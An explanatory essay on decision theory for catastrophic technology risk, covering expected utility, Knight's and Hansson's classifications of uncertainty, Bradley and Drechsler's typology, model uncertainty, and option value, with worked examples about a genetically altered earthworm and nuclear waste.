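# Types of decision uncertainty and the decision rules suited to catastrophic technology risk

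## What a decision about a possible catastrophe requires us to know

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they cannot be sure what each option will bring. Risk analysis, a related practical field, grew out of public worry about new technologies in the late 1960s. Risk analysts estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2004) that their methods suit well-defined dangers from well-known technologies, such as an accidental explosion or the cancers that follow exposure to a particular chemical. The methods work much less well for a technology that nobody has used yet and that might do enormous harm. The standard calculation requires several kinds of knowledge, and people deciding whether to allow such a technology often have very little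 of it.

### The decision table

Decision theorists usually begin with a table. The rows are the options, and the columns are the possible states of the world, meaning the facts that affect the result and that the chooser neither knows nor controls. Each cell holds the outcome of one option in one state. Hansson's *Decision Theory* (1994), an introduction that grew partly out of a report for the Swedish National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel, also includes other people's decisions in the states.

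*The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson, 2005) gives the example of a proposal to release a genetically altered earthworm that aerates the soil more efficiently than the common earthworm and will eventually replace it everywhere. Suppose that an agency has to decide, and its only remaining worry is that the worm might slowly ruin the soil. The numbers in brackets are made-up utilities, which express how good or bad each outcome is. Only their relative size matters.

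| | The worm does the soil no harm | The worm slowly ruins the soil |
|---|---|---|
| Release the worm | Better soil and larger harvests (10) | Failing harvests wherever the worm has spread (−1,000) |
| Keep the worm in the laboratory | Soil as it is now (0) | Soil as it is now (0) |

The dominant rule for using such a table is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the chooser multiplies the utility of every outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

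expected utility = p₁×u₁ + p₂×u₂ + … + pₙ×uₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome, u₁ is its utility, and so on through all n outcomes. The chooser takes the option with the highest total. The more general name is expected value, which also covers sums in money or lives. If the probability of ruin is 1 in 1,000, releasing the worm scores 0.999×10 − 0.001×1,000, or 8.99, against 0 for keeping it, so the agency should release it. If the probability is 2 in 100, releasing it scores −10.2, so the agency should not. The decision changes at a probability of 1 in 101. If the agency had rated the ruined soil at −10,000, the decision would change at 1 in 1,001.

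The arithmetic is easy because the agency assumed a good deal in drawing up the table, starting with the options in its rows. It listed two, and the formula can only pick the better one. It cannot produce a third, such as releasing a sterile strain on one island. Hansson calls a list of options closed when nobody can add to it and open when somebody can. He notes that open lists are very common in life, while theorists usually assume closed ones. They do so because a problem with an open list generally has no definitive solution, since a better option may still turn up.

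The columns also have to be complete. If the worm could do some other damage that nobody on the agency's staff has thought of, that damage has no column, so the sum leaves it out. The agency's officials took the probability of ruin from soil biologists rather than measuring it themselves. The result is therefore only as good as their grounds for trusting those biologists, which the formula does not show.

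Finally, the decision requires a numerical value for every outcome. Hansson says that in many practical problems people's information about values is much less precise, perhaps no more than an incomplete ranking. Decision theorists conventionally leave the choice of values to ethics or politics. If a general wants to win a war, the theorist tries to tell him how to win it and doesn't address whether he ought to want to.

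### Certainty, risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The oldest way of sorting decisions by what the chooser knows concerns only one of these requirements, the probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) wanted to explain why businesses make profits, and found that people used the word "risk" for two different things. He kept "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and used "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A fire insurer faces risk. It does not know which houses will burn, but it has records of how many in a thousand burn each year, so it can treat the losses as a regular cost. Uncertainty in Knight's sense arises when nobody can assemble a group of similar cases, because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

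In their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, Luce and Raiffa turned this into a classification that later writers still quote. Under certainty, each action leads to one known outcome. Under risk, each action leads to one of several outcomes whose probabilities the chooser knows. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are completely unknown or not even meaningful. Hansson objected that many decisions, perhaps most, fall between the last two. When he left his umbrella at home one morning, for example, he knew only that the probability of rain was more than 5 per cent and less than 99. He therefore reserved "uncertainty" for partial knowledge of the probabilities and called having no such knowledge "ignorance". The resulting scale has four steps: certainty, risk, uncertainty and ignorance.

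| Situation | What the chooser knows about the probabilities | The earthworm case |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Which state of the world is the true one | Trials have settled that the worm is harmless |
| Risk | The exact probability of each state | Many earlier releases show ruin in 1 case in 1,000 |
| Uncertainty | Something, but no exact figures | Biologists put the probability of ruin between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20 |
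| Ignorance | Nothing | Nobody can say whether ruin is likely or unlikely |

In the third row, the formula already cannot settle the agency's choice, because the range runs from well below 1 in 101 to well above it, and expected utility favours release at one end and refusal at the other. Authors use the terms differently. In the widest usage, which Hansson adopts in his later papers, a decision under uncertainty is any choice in which the chooser knows the possible outcomes but knows their probabilities only imprecisely or, in the extreme case called ignorance, not at all.

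People almost never decide under risk, according to Hansson (2004) in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. The only clear cases are textbook ones, with dice or coins known to be fair. When people treat a real decision as one under risk, they are choosing to simplify it. That is often sensible. For example, a manufacturer with long records of a component's failures can act as if it knew the failure rate. But an expert's estimate for a new kind of component looks the same on paper and deserves much less trust. Hansson calls overlooking this difference the "tuxedo syndrome". In his 2005 paper, he complains that risk analysts tend to proceed as if they were at a roulette table, when a decision about a new technology is more like entering an unexplored jungle. The explorer knows that there are tigers but not how likely an attack is, and the jungle may also hold dangerous species that nobody has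 described.

Bayesians would reject this picture. In Bayesian decision theory, a probability is a person's degree of belief, and a rational person has one for every statement about the world. The agency therefore always faces risk, because it always has some degree of belief that the worm will ruin the soil. Bayesians are right that the agency cannot avoid acting. If it releases the worm, it behaves like an expected-utility maximiser who puts the probability of ruin below 1 in 101. But a probability inferred from the choice cannot help the agency make it. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Leonard Savage, who set out the principles of the theory, held that it was valid only in a "small world", one in which it is always feasible to look before you leap. Hansson adds that no one could keep track of a probability for everything. People treat many uncertain beliefs as settled and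 reconsider them when the stakes rise. For example, someone who has checked a revolver will happily say that it is unloaded, but will still object if a friend points it at his head and offers to pull the trigger.

### What sets a technological catastrophe apart

A technological catastrophe is harm from a technology that affects a whole region, a whole population or all of humanity, and that is too severe for the survivors to repair. The ruin of farmland across a continent would qualify, but a factory fire that harmed only the people inside would not.

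Catastrophic failures of a technology leave little or no record from which to estimate their frequency. Hansson explains that one can learn how often the airbag in a particular car fails by collecting statistics from collisions. A new design has no such statistics, and even a technology used for decades may have had too few serious failures to estimate a rate. He gives the example of nuclear reactors, since most types in use had never had a serious accident. Analysts have nonetheless published probability estimates. Hansson quotes one from 1985 that the worst meltdown normally considered would kill 50,000 people and had a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor-year, which gives 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor-year. No one could have observed such a low accident rate, because it implies one such accident, on average, in every 100 million years of reactor operation.

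Analysts can calculate the probability of an accident by listing the chains of events that could lead to it and combining the probabilities of the steps. This is a good way to find weak points in a design, but the result can be wrong because an accident can happen in ways that nobody listed and the steps may depend on one another. Hansson's entry *Risk* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 probability of failing. If the failures were independent, the probability of all three failing together would be one in a billion. But one fire could destroy all three, so the true probability may be far higher, and nobody knows by how much.

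We may also be unable to learn from failure, as engineers normally do, because the first failure could be the catastrophe itself. Before airbags came into wide use around 1990, engineers tested them in simulated crashes with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. The airbags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, and engineers then studied the real accidents to make such injuries rarer and milder.

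The lack of repetition also weakens a common argument for maximising expected utility, which is that it gives the best results in the long run. Hansson accepts the argument for traffic. If experts correctly expect 300 deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, a law on seat belts will in fact save about 100 people a year, because chance evens out over so many accidents. He then compares a 1 in 1,000 probability of an event that kills fifty people with a 1 in 10 probability of an event that kills one. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, yet nobody can say in advance which choice will lead to fewer deaths, and Hansson sees no compelling reason, in a case taken by itself, to go by the expected figure. A regulator can get round this by applying the rule to a large bundle of decisions, as with the control of chemicals, so that good and bad luck cancel out. But no bundle is large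 enough to absorb a loss that ends the series. Knight had noticed something similar. He could hardly imagine an intelligent person treating any single case as wholly isolated, except where that person's whole fortune or life was at stake. (Expected utility has other defences, which appeal to the consistency of a person's preferences and do not depend on repetition.)

Irreversibility is different from the lack of a second try, though the two often occur together. An agency that keeps the worm in the laboratory this year can still release it next year, but nobody can call the worm back once it has replaced the common earthworm. This is a reason to wait, but not a decisive one, because waiting can also do permanent harm, for example if people die in a famine that the better soil would have prevented.

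The harm would also fall on people who had no say. Expected utility, as risk analysts use it, adds up deaths regardless of who runs the risk and who gains from it. Suppose we must expose either one person to a 90 per cent probability of death or a hundred people to a 1 per cent probability each. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so the rule favours the first option, which many people would think unfair to the one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk suggests that people may impose some risks on one another as part of a fair exchange, as when we drive through each other's towns. It is hard to see what a farmer on another continent who never wanted the worm, or children born after the soil has failed, would get in exchange.

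### Great uncertainty

Knight's distinction concerns probabilities alone, and the agency may lack a good deal more than those. Hansson speaks of great uncertainty when other kinds of information are missing too. Other writers call it deep uncertainty. His case in 2004 was nanotechnology, where critics feared self-replicating machines and enthusiasts promised the end of major diseases, and nobody knew whether either was technically possible. He had set out four kinds of missing knowledge in *Decision making under great uncertainty* (1996), and all four can arise with the earthworm:

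- Option uncertainty: the agency does not know which courses of action it has, for instance whether breeders could produce a worm that does the same work and then dies out.
- Consequence uncertainty: it does not know what the release would do to the soil or how probable each effect is, and it may not have thought of every effect.
- Expert-advice uncertainty: it cannot tell whether the biologists who call the worm safe have good grounds for their confidence.
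- Value uncertainty: it does not know how to weigh larger harvests now against poorer soil for people not yet born, or whose view of that should count.

Theorists and lawmakers have proposed other rules for people who cannot fill in the formula. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before scientists have established that the threat is real. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which in the table above means keeping the worm in the laboratory. Maximin needs no probabilities, but it needs a complete table. If keeping the worm could lead to a famine worse than the ruined soil, and the agency has left the famine out of the table, maximin will lead the agency to the wrong option.

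## How uncertainties in decisions are classified

In *Decision making under great uncertainty*, Hansson subdivides some of his four kinds of missing knowledge. Option uncertainty, which he calls "uncertainty of demarcation", has a milder and a more severe form. In the milder form, people agree on what they want to achieve but may not have listed every way of achieving it. In the more severe form, they disagree on what the decision is about. In a debate on nuclear waste, an engineer may think the issue is where to put the waste from existing reactors, while an environmentalist thinks it is whether the country should have reactors at all. Both may reason faultlessly and still reach different conclusions because they have drawn up different decision tables.

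Expert-advice uncertainty, or "uncertainty of reliance", also has two forms. Sometimes the acknowledged experts disagree, as when two soil biologists give the agency different estimates of the damage. At other times people disagree about who the experts are. If farmers say that they know their soil better than any biologist, the agency can't settle the matter by asking more biologists. Hansson treats this uncertainty as a separate kind because, for someone who is not an expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger, and experts often fail to realise this.

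Consequence uncertainty is most severe when the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, a situation called unknown possibilities. Hansson proposes strategies for each kind of uncertainty, which is the main practical reason for distinguishing them. An agency that has not identified all its options can postpone its decision and search for better options, but searching would help little if its only difficulty were that people disagree about how much future harvests matter.

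Other schemes are coarser. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a study of how to manage an invasive crayfish, uses a scheme by Sahlin and colleagues that sorts decisions into four types, based only on whether the decision maker can put probabilities on the outcomes and whether her values are clear. In one type, for example, an environmental manager knows exactly what she wants but has too little information to say how likely the crayfish is to spread. The scheme is easy to apply, but it has no separate category for missing options or doubts about the experts.

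### Bradley and Drechsler's three dimensions

Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, start from the decision table in the form that Savage gave it. They list six things that a person with such a table may be unsure about:

1. what states and consequences there are;
2. which actions are available;
3. which state is the actual one;
4. what each action would lead to in each state;
5. how much each consequence is worth;
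6. which decision rule to use.

In Savage's own example, only the third item is uncertain. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. She knows the outcome of each action with a good egg and with a rotten one, and how much she would mind each outcome, so she is unsure only about the condition of the egg. An agency deciding about a new organism may be unsure about all six items.

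Bradley and Drechsler classify these uncertainties by nature, object and severity. An uncertainty's nature is modal if it is about what is possible, empirical if it is about what is the case, and normative if it is about what is desirable. Its object is either the actual world or a world that might have been. Uncertainty about a world that might have been is counterfactual, and it matters because people have to think about actions they will never take. For example, a driver at a fork in an unfamiliar road wonders where the left turn would lead, decides that it would be a dead end, and goes right.

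Nature and object together give a table with six cells. In the earthworm case, the cells would contain questions like these:

| | Empirical | Normative | Modal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | State uncertainty: does the soil carry a fungus that the worm could spread? | Ethical uncertainty: how bad is a ruined field compared with a poor harvest? | State-space uncertainty: what else could be true of the soil that would affect the result? |
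| Counterfactual | "Option uncertainty": what would happen to infected soil if we released the worm? | Act-value uncertainty: how good an act would releasing the worm be? | Act-space uncertainty: could any way of releasing the worm leave infected soil unharmed? |

Bradley and Drechsler include act-value and act-space uncertainty in their classification only tentatively. They use "ethical" to mean anything to do with what matters to the person deciding, so a car buyer who cannot choose between speed and comfort has ethical uncertainty.

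The uncertainty in every cell is also graded by severity. The four levels are certainty, mild uncertainty, severe uncertainty and ignorance, and they extend the four-step scale for probabilities to judgements of any kind. People are mildly uncertain when they know enough to make a precise judgement, and severely uncertain when they can make only a partial or imprecise one. When judging values, for example, a person may know precisely how much she would give up for a benefit or have only a vague idea.

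The term "option uncertainty" has two meanings. Bradley and Drechsler use it for not knowing what an action would lead to in a given state. In the other sense, which corresponds to Hansson's uncertainty of demarcation, it means not knowing which actions are available. An agency could have a complete list of actions and still be very uncertain about what each would lead to in a given state, so "act-outcome uncertainty" is a safer name for Bradley and Drechsler's kind. Their term makes sense under Savage's definition of an act, which identifies it by what it leads to in every state. Someone who does not know whether her umbrella would keep her dry in rain then doesn't know whether the act open to her is the one that keeps her dry in rain or the one that does not.

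The two schemes match only in part:

| Hansson's kind | Nearest equivalent in Bradley and Drechsler |
|---|---|
| Option uncertainty, unfinished list | Act-space uncertainty |
| Option uncertainty, unsettled question | None |
| Consequence uncertainty, outcomes known | State uncertainty and act-outcome uncertainty |
| Consequence uncertainty, unknown possibilities | State-space uncertainty |
| Expert-advice uncertainty | None, but it adds to the severity of other kinds |
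| Value uncertainty | Ethical uncertainty and act-value uncertainty |

The gaps come from the different starting points. Bradley and Drechsler begin with a table, which someone can draw up only after settling what the decision is about. They also have no separate category for doubts about experts. In their scheme, severity depends on how much relevant information a person has, how coherent it is and how well she can reason from it, so experts who contradict one another make the uncertainty more severe. That is reasonable, but an agency with hardly any data could end up at the same level of severity as one with plenty of data from a company it distrusts. The first needs more research, while the second needs someone independent to check the research it has. Hansson's scheme has no category for doubt about which decision rule to use.

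Bradley and Drechsler's state-space uncertainty also shows how much a decision can depend on which columns a table includes. The columns make up the state space, the full list of states that the decision maker treats as possible. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes it as a list of "known unknowns" and notes that decision theory assumes people do not consider unlisted ones. According to *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), theory also gives no guidance on how to draw up the list, and people can list too few states or too many. If the agency leaves out the column in which the worm ruins the soil, releasing the worm gives a better result in every remaining column, and keeping it in the laboratory looks plainly mistaken. If the agency adds a column for every disaster that anyone can imagine, hardly any option will be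 worse than another in every column, so it can rule out almost nothing. The paper considers it too rigid to require that a state be either wholly on the list or wholly off it.

### Uncertainty inside a model

In practice, the agency would probably ask scientists to model the soil with the worm in it. In *Defining Uncertainty*, Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) classify the uncertainties in decisions that rest on models. They define uncertainty broadly, as any departure from complete determinism, which they consider an unachievable ideal. Their classification has three dimensions: location, level and nature. Of the dimensions in Bradley and Drechsler's scheme, only severity has a close counterpart here, which is level.

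Location means the place in the model where the uncertainty arises. It may be in any of the following:

- the context, meaning what the modellers include and leave out, such as the birds that eat the worms;
- the model itself, either because its equations misdescribe how worms affect drainage or because the computer program contains a mistake;
- the inputs, such as future rainfall;
- the parameters, such as a breeding rate that the modellers estimated from laboratory colonies.

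All of these feed into the uncertainty of the model's final result. The levels of uncertainty start at certainty. Next come statistical uncertainty, where the modellers can state probabilities, and scenario uncertainty, where they can describe possible futures but not their probabilities. The last two levels are ignorance that the modellers recognise and ignorance that they do not. The nature of an uncertainty depends on whether it comes from gaps in our knowledge or from variation in the thing itself. Scientists could measure the breeding rate better, but rainfall will vary from year to year however long they study it. Research does not always reduce uncertainty because, as Walker and colleagues point out, new knowledge can show a process to be more complicated than anyone thought. For example, a field trial might show that the new worm also drives out a beetle that nobody had included in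 the model.

They deliberately take the modellers' point of view, which leaves out uncertainty about how to value the results. Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006), in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*, objected that this may exclude the most important sources of uncertainty. Before anyone runs a model, someone has to turn a goal such as healthy soil into something measurable, such as tonnes of wheat per hectare, and afterwards someone has to combine the preferences of the people affected. Norton and colleagues also complained that the scheme does not link its classes to methods for dealing with them, and warned that sorting uncertainties into separate classes may lead people to assume that their effects add up, when one may greatly amplify another. This last concern is especially relevant to catastrophes. For example, a slightly wrong breeding rate might do little harm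 to a population forecast in normal weather but make it useless in a drought.

In *Uncertainty in policy relevant sciences* (2006), Krayer von Krauss, a co-author of the scheme, tried it out on genetically modified crops. He interviewed experts about whether herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape could give rise to "super weeds" and about transgene silencing, in which an inserted gene stops working. The experts used the scheme's concepts inconsistently, despite his efforts to explain them. Still, the interviews revealed deeper uncertainty than the statistical kind that scientists commonly report. The scheme therefore seems useful as a list of things to ask experts about, but an agency should hesitate to compare two experts' answers as if they had used the same scale.

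### What we do not know and what we have not decided

All these schemes treat uncertainty mainly as a lack of knowledge. Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, argues that the word also covers choices a person has not yet made. She may be uncertain whether a book is a translation, which she could look up, or whether she will read it, which she has to decide. Hansson calls the first case epistemic uncertainty and the second agentive uncertainty. The same matter can be epistemic for one person and agentive for another, as when a student does not know what grade she will get because her teacher has not yet decided.

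The distinction affects any plan with several steps. Suppose the agency considers releasing the worm on one fenced plot and killing every worm there at the first sign of damage. If the agency controls its later choices, it can treat the whole plan as a single decision. If a future director might give in to farmers who like the larger harvests, the agency should estimate how that director will behave, as it would for an outsider.

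Hansson gives no general rule for when people should treat their own future choices as something to decide and when as something to predict, and the better attitude differs between his examples. A secret agent resolves never to talk under torture and therefore volunteers for a dangerous mission, although she knows more secrets than her colleagues. She would do better to predict whether she would really stay silent. Another woman wants to stay faithful to her partner but tells herself, over drinks with another man, that she can't control what happens next, when she would do better to treat it as her decision. In a third example, someone who has just resolved to go to the gym twice a week could reasonably either buy a yearly membership or not. Most beginners don't keep such resolutions, but paying in advance might help her keep hers.

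Much of Hansson's uncertainty of demarcation is agentive. He says that people facing great uncertainty have to settle which issues they are deciding, whether to decide them together or separately, when to decide, and whether to gather more information first. Research can inform these choices, but it can't reveal whether a decision about nuclear waste is "really" about energy policy. It would also be odd for the people in charge to assign a probability to each answer. A teacher still has to choose a grade, even if the student can usefully estimate her chance of a good one.

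### Whether one probability function can cover everything

Bradley and Drechsler argue against the Bayesian view that a single probability function can capture all uncertainty. They call this the default view in statistics, economics and philosophy, though they admit that perhaps nobody holds it without qualification. They accept that people can often convert other kinds of uncertainty into uncertainty about the state of the world, but claim that doing so makes uncertainty about the state more severe.

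Their example is the umbrella. Even if you knew that it was going to rain, you might not know whether the umbrella would keep you dry, because it might have holes or the wind might blow it inside out. This is act-outcome uncertainty, and there are three ways to get rid of it:

- You can describe the states more finely, with separate columns for every strength of wind and every condition of the umbrella. But nobody can list all the relevant circumstances, and if the world is partly random, even a complete list would not fix the outcome.
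- You can define the states by what your actions would lead to. In one state you would stay dry with the umbrella and get wet without it, and in another you would get wet either way. Every cell then has a definite outcome, but you need probabilities for statements about what would happen if you did various things, and these are much harder to find than the frequency of rain.
- You can describe the outcome more vaguely, as "having an open umbrella in the rain". You can be sure of getting that, but not of how good it is, since you may still get soaked and the rain may be very cold. You have exchanged act-outcome uncertainty for value uncertainty.

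The states in the earthworm table are defined by the action's outcomes, since both columns describe what a release would do to the soil. This made the table tidy, but nobody could get its probabilities just by testing soil samples.

Values raise the same difficulty. Someone who believes there are facts about what is good can treat value uncertainty as uncertainty about those facts. She then needs a probability for statements such as "a ruined field is a hundred times as bad as a lost harvest", and Bradley and Drechsler think such statements are much harder to settle than ordinary factual ones. Someone who believes values are only preferences might describe value uncertainty as uncertainty about our own tastes. That could be true of a car buyer, but it is less plausible for a person choosing between the violin and fencing, because whichever she takes up will shape her tastes.

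Bradley and Drechsler sum this up by saying that "in a very rough sense, total uncertainty is conserved". They argue from examples and do not define a quantity that could be conserved, so the claim is best read as a generalisation.

A Bayesian can reply that the severity was there from the start. Suppose you put the probability of rain at 0.4 and the probability that the umbrella would keep you dry in rain at 0.9. You can divide the rain column into "rain, and the umbrella would work", with probability 0.36, and "rain, and the umbrella would fail", with probability 0.04. These figures are as precise as the original ones. If you had no idea whether the umbrella would work, the new columns would have vague probabilities, but only because you were already that uncertain before you divided the column.

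Bradley and Drechsler could answer that the new states combine statements about several actions. Suppose you also own a raincoat that would keep you dry in rain with probability 0.8. Given that it rains, the probability that both would work could be anything from 0.7 to 0.8, depending on how likely the same winds are to make both fail. So converting the uncertainty has created new imprecision. But this doesn't affect the choice, because the expected utility of taking the umbrella depends on its own probability of working, 0.9, and that of taking the raincoat on 0.8, not on the probability that both would work. In cases like this, where we can name the outcomes, the Bayesian's argument is stronger.

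Bayesians also have a positive reason for insisting on one function, which is that people have to combine different sorts of uncertainty in order to act. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) makes the point with a coin that may not be fair. Someone who refuses to put a probability on its being fair can only say how uncertain the next toss would be if the chance of heads were this or that. Bradley and Drechsler prefer to represent such a person's beliefs by a whole set of probability functions. They concede that there is much less agreement on how people with such beliefs should choose. (In Daniel Ellsberg's well-known experiments, most people chose in ways that no single probability function fits, but this does not show that they were right to.)

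The Bayesian reply is much weaker for outcomes that nobody has thought of, which Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss as "limited awareness" in *Beyond Uncertainty*. The agency could add a catch-all column headed "anything else". Suppose it gives this column a probability of 1 in 1,000, and gives the same probability to the ruin of the soil, which has a utility of −1,000. Releasing the worm then scores 0.998×10 − 0.001×1,000 + 0.001×u, or 8.98 + 0.001×u, where u is the utility of the unknown outcome. If keeping the worm in the laboratory still scores 0, the agency should release it when u is above −8,980 and refuse when u is below that. Nobody can say whether the utility of an unimagined outcome would be above or below that figure, and the probability of 1 in 1,000 was also a guess. Bradley and Drechsler think the catch-all column works when the possible consequences are known and only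 some of the states are missing, though it makes the uncertainty more severe. When consequences may be missing too, they see no way to convert the uncertainty into another kind.

Some Bayesians would respond by giving extra credit to reversible options. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) separates uncertainty that a clairvoyant could remove by answering an unambiguous question from a more troublesome kind that would take a psychic. It also shows that expected utility already accounts for one common notion of flexibility. An agency that might learn next year whether the fungus is present can calculate the value of waiting, because it can list the possible findings and what it would do after each. It cannot do this for a surprise it cannot describe, so it would have to set the extra credit for flexibility by judgement.

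## Not knowing all the options

Waste from nuclear reactors stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Engineers have proposed several ways to dispose of it, but Hansson points out that someone might discover a better one a year after the waste is buried. A government in this position has an unfinished list of options, which is the milder form of option uncertainty.

Hansson describes three responses. The government can treat its list as complete and carry out the best option on it, which he calls closure. It can put off the decision while it searches for better options, which he calls active postponement, as opposed to passive postponement, in which nobody searches. Or it can carry out a reversible option now while it searches for a better one, which he calls semi-closure.

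| Response | What happens to the waste | Does anyone search for a better method? |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The government buries it for good | No |
| Semi-closure | The government buries it in a way that lets people take it out again | Yes |
| Active postponement | It stays in temporary storage | Yes |
| Passive postponement | It stays in temporary storage | No |

Hansson gives five questions to help choose among the three responses. For nuclear waste, they might be answered as follows:

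- Do all the available options have serious drawbacks? If so, this counts against closure. Nobody can test a repository over the thousands of years for which it has to hold, so the government has some reason to keep looking.
- Does the problem get worse with time? If so, this counts against active postponement. Spent fuel gives off less heat and radiation as it ages, which makes it easier to handle. But stores on the surface need guards and repairs, and more waste arrives for as long as the reactors run.
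- Is the best reversible option much worse than the best option overall? If so, this counts against semi-closure. A repository that engineers can easily reopen may also be easier for thieves to enter.
- Is the search costly? If so, this counts against both semi-closure and active postponement. A country with only a few reactors may find decades of research hard to pay for.
- Is there a substantial risk that nobody will carry the search through? If so, this counts against semi-closure and even more against active postponement. If the research stops under semi-closure, the waste is at least underground.

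The questions show which response an answer counts against, but not how heavily it counts. Hansson also says people usually cannot choose the type of response first and the option afterwards. For example, whether semi-closure is sensible depends on how good the particular retrievable repository is. The government therefore has to compare complete plans, such as "this repository, with a review in thirty years" and "this temporary store, with that research programme".

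A parliament may be unable to choose even if each member can. In another of Hansson's examples, three factions of about the same size vote on what to do with nuclear waste. The options are the nuclear industry's proposal, a safer but much more expensive proposal from independent scientists, and postponement for further study. The "economists" rank the industry's proposal first, postponement second and the expensive proposal last. The "ethicists" don't want to leave the problem to later generations, so they rank the expensive proposal first and postponement last. The "environmentalists" trust neither proposal, so they rank postponement first and the industry's proposal last. Two of the three factions then prefer the expensive proposal to the industry's, two prefer postponement to the expensive proposal, and two prefer the industry's proposal to postponement, so a majority would vote to replace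 whichever option wins. Meanwhile the waste stays in storage, and the country could drift into passive postponement, which no faction proposed.

### Disagreement about what the decision is

In the more severe form of option uncertainty, people disagree about what they are deciding. Hansson finds four "decision horizons" in the debate on nuclear waste. A decision horizon is the boundary someone draws between what is open to change in a decision and what they take as given.

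| Horizon | What people take as given | What they think the decision is about | Who tends to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste disposal | The existing reactors | How to dispose of the waste safely | Nuclear waste experts |
| Energy production | How society distributes and consumes energy | How to produce energy | The nuclear industry |
| Energy system | The rest of the social system | How to produce, distribute and consume energy | Environmentalists |
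| Social system | Nothing | How to organise society | Environmentalists |

Hansson considers all four compatible with rational decision-making. People who want major social change usually prefer wide horizons, while defenders of the status quo prefer narrow ones. Professional decision analysts also prefer narrow horizons, partly because these make their mathematical models easier to apply. A horizon also covers a period of time, and a badly chosen period can lead to bad decisions. For example, a smoker who considers only the next cigarette will never find a good reason to stop.

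Hansson proposes two remedies. The first is to divide the problem. Environmentalists would accept that the existing waste has to go somewhere, whatever they think of reactors, and the industry would accept that waste is a legitimate argument in the separate debate on energy. The second is to merge the parties' horizons by choosing the narrowest one that includes everything they want to consider. Merging can reveal new options. People who discuss only how to produce energy, for example, may overlook that saving it would be better than producing more. But wide decisions are hard to think through, so Hansson recommends merging the horizons only if the parties cannot all agree on how to divide the problem.

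Requiring everyone's agreement protects people from a misleading division of the problem, but it also lets one party block a useful one. This gives a strong position to whoever wants the widest debate. Environmentalists who refuse every division get the social system horizon, which some of them wanted anyway. They may also have an honest reason to refuse, because a safe repository would remove one of the main arguments against building more reactors, so the two decisions are not really separate. The existing waste still needs somewhere to go, and a government could reasonably dispose of it over an objection, provided that it does not treat this as permission to produce more.

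People may have to settle more than the boundary of a decision. Hansson (2018), in *Risk Analysis under Structural Uncertainty*, adds that they may start without agreed criteria for a successful decision, and that this is common in safety management. They have to define the decision while they are making it.

### What an open option is worth

Semi-closure and active postponement both keep options open, and economists have worked out when this is worthwhile. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and separate work by Claude Henry examined irreversible decisions whose benefits are uncertain. Arrow and Fisher concluded that uncertainty can reduce the net benefits of an activity with environmental costs, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity somewhat.

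Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in its simplest form. An owner can develop a piece of wild land now, develop it in a second period, or leave it alone. Development is irreversible. At the start of the second period, the owner learns how much the land would be worth developed and how much it would be worth wild. If she has waited, she then takes whichever is better:

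value of waiting with learning = B₁ + E[max(W, D)]

Here B₁ is the benefit of the wild land in the first period, W and D are the second-period benefits of leaving it wild and of developing it, max means the larger of the two, and E means the expected value. If she expected to learn nothing, she would have to take whichever is better on average:

value of waiting without learning = B₁ + max(E[W], E[D])

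The first value is never lower than the second, because an owner who learns something can always ignore it. Economists call the difference the option value, or quasi-option value, of leaving the land alone. This value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since both formulas use ordinary expected values. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, used the second formula when they should have used the first.

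The same reasoning applies to a new technology that nobody could recall. Suppose that deploying it now brings a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period it brings a further 50 with probability 0.8, or a loss of 200 with probability 0.2. The expected value of deploying now is

10 + 0.8×50 − 0.2×200 = 10.

Never deploying the technology is worth 0, so a regulator who considers only "now" and "never" will deploy it. But suppose that she can wait for one period and find out which outcome would follow. She will deploy the technology if it is safe and abandon it if it isn't, so waiting is worth

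0.8×50 + 0.2×0 = 40.

Waiting costs her the first-period benefit of 10 and saves her an expected loss of 40. The net gain is 30.

The regulator's research may not reveal the answer. Deploying in the second period would then have an expected value of 0.8×50 − 0.2×200 = 0, which is no better than giving up. So if r is the probability that waiting reveals the answer, waiting is worth 40r, which is more than 10 when r is above 0.25. The regulator can therefore have good reason to wait even if the research will probably fail.

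The example also shows why authors give different figures for option value. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning for someone who has waited from the net value of postponing. If the regulator is certain to learn, the value of learning here is 40 and the net value of postponing is 30, because she gives up 10 to learn. Fisher had treated the two concepts as equivalent, but in this case it is the net value that measures how much better it is for her to wait.

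In these models the list of options is complete, and people learn only about outcomes. The models can be extended to an unfinished list if someone can estimate the chance of finding a new option. Suppose that the regulator cannot find out whether the technology is safe, but engineers might use the delay to design a version that brings the 50 without risking the loss. If they succeed with probability s, waiting is worth 50s, which is more than 10 when s is above 0.2. But s is hard to estimate because it is the probability of finding something that nobody has yet thought of. Past searches for safer designs may give some idea of it, but the estimate will be much rougher than the arithmetic makes it look.

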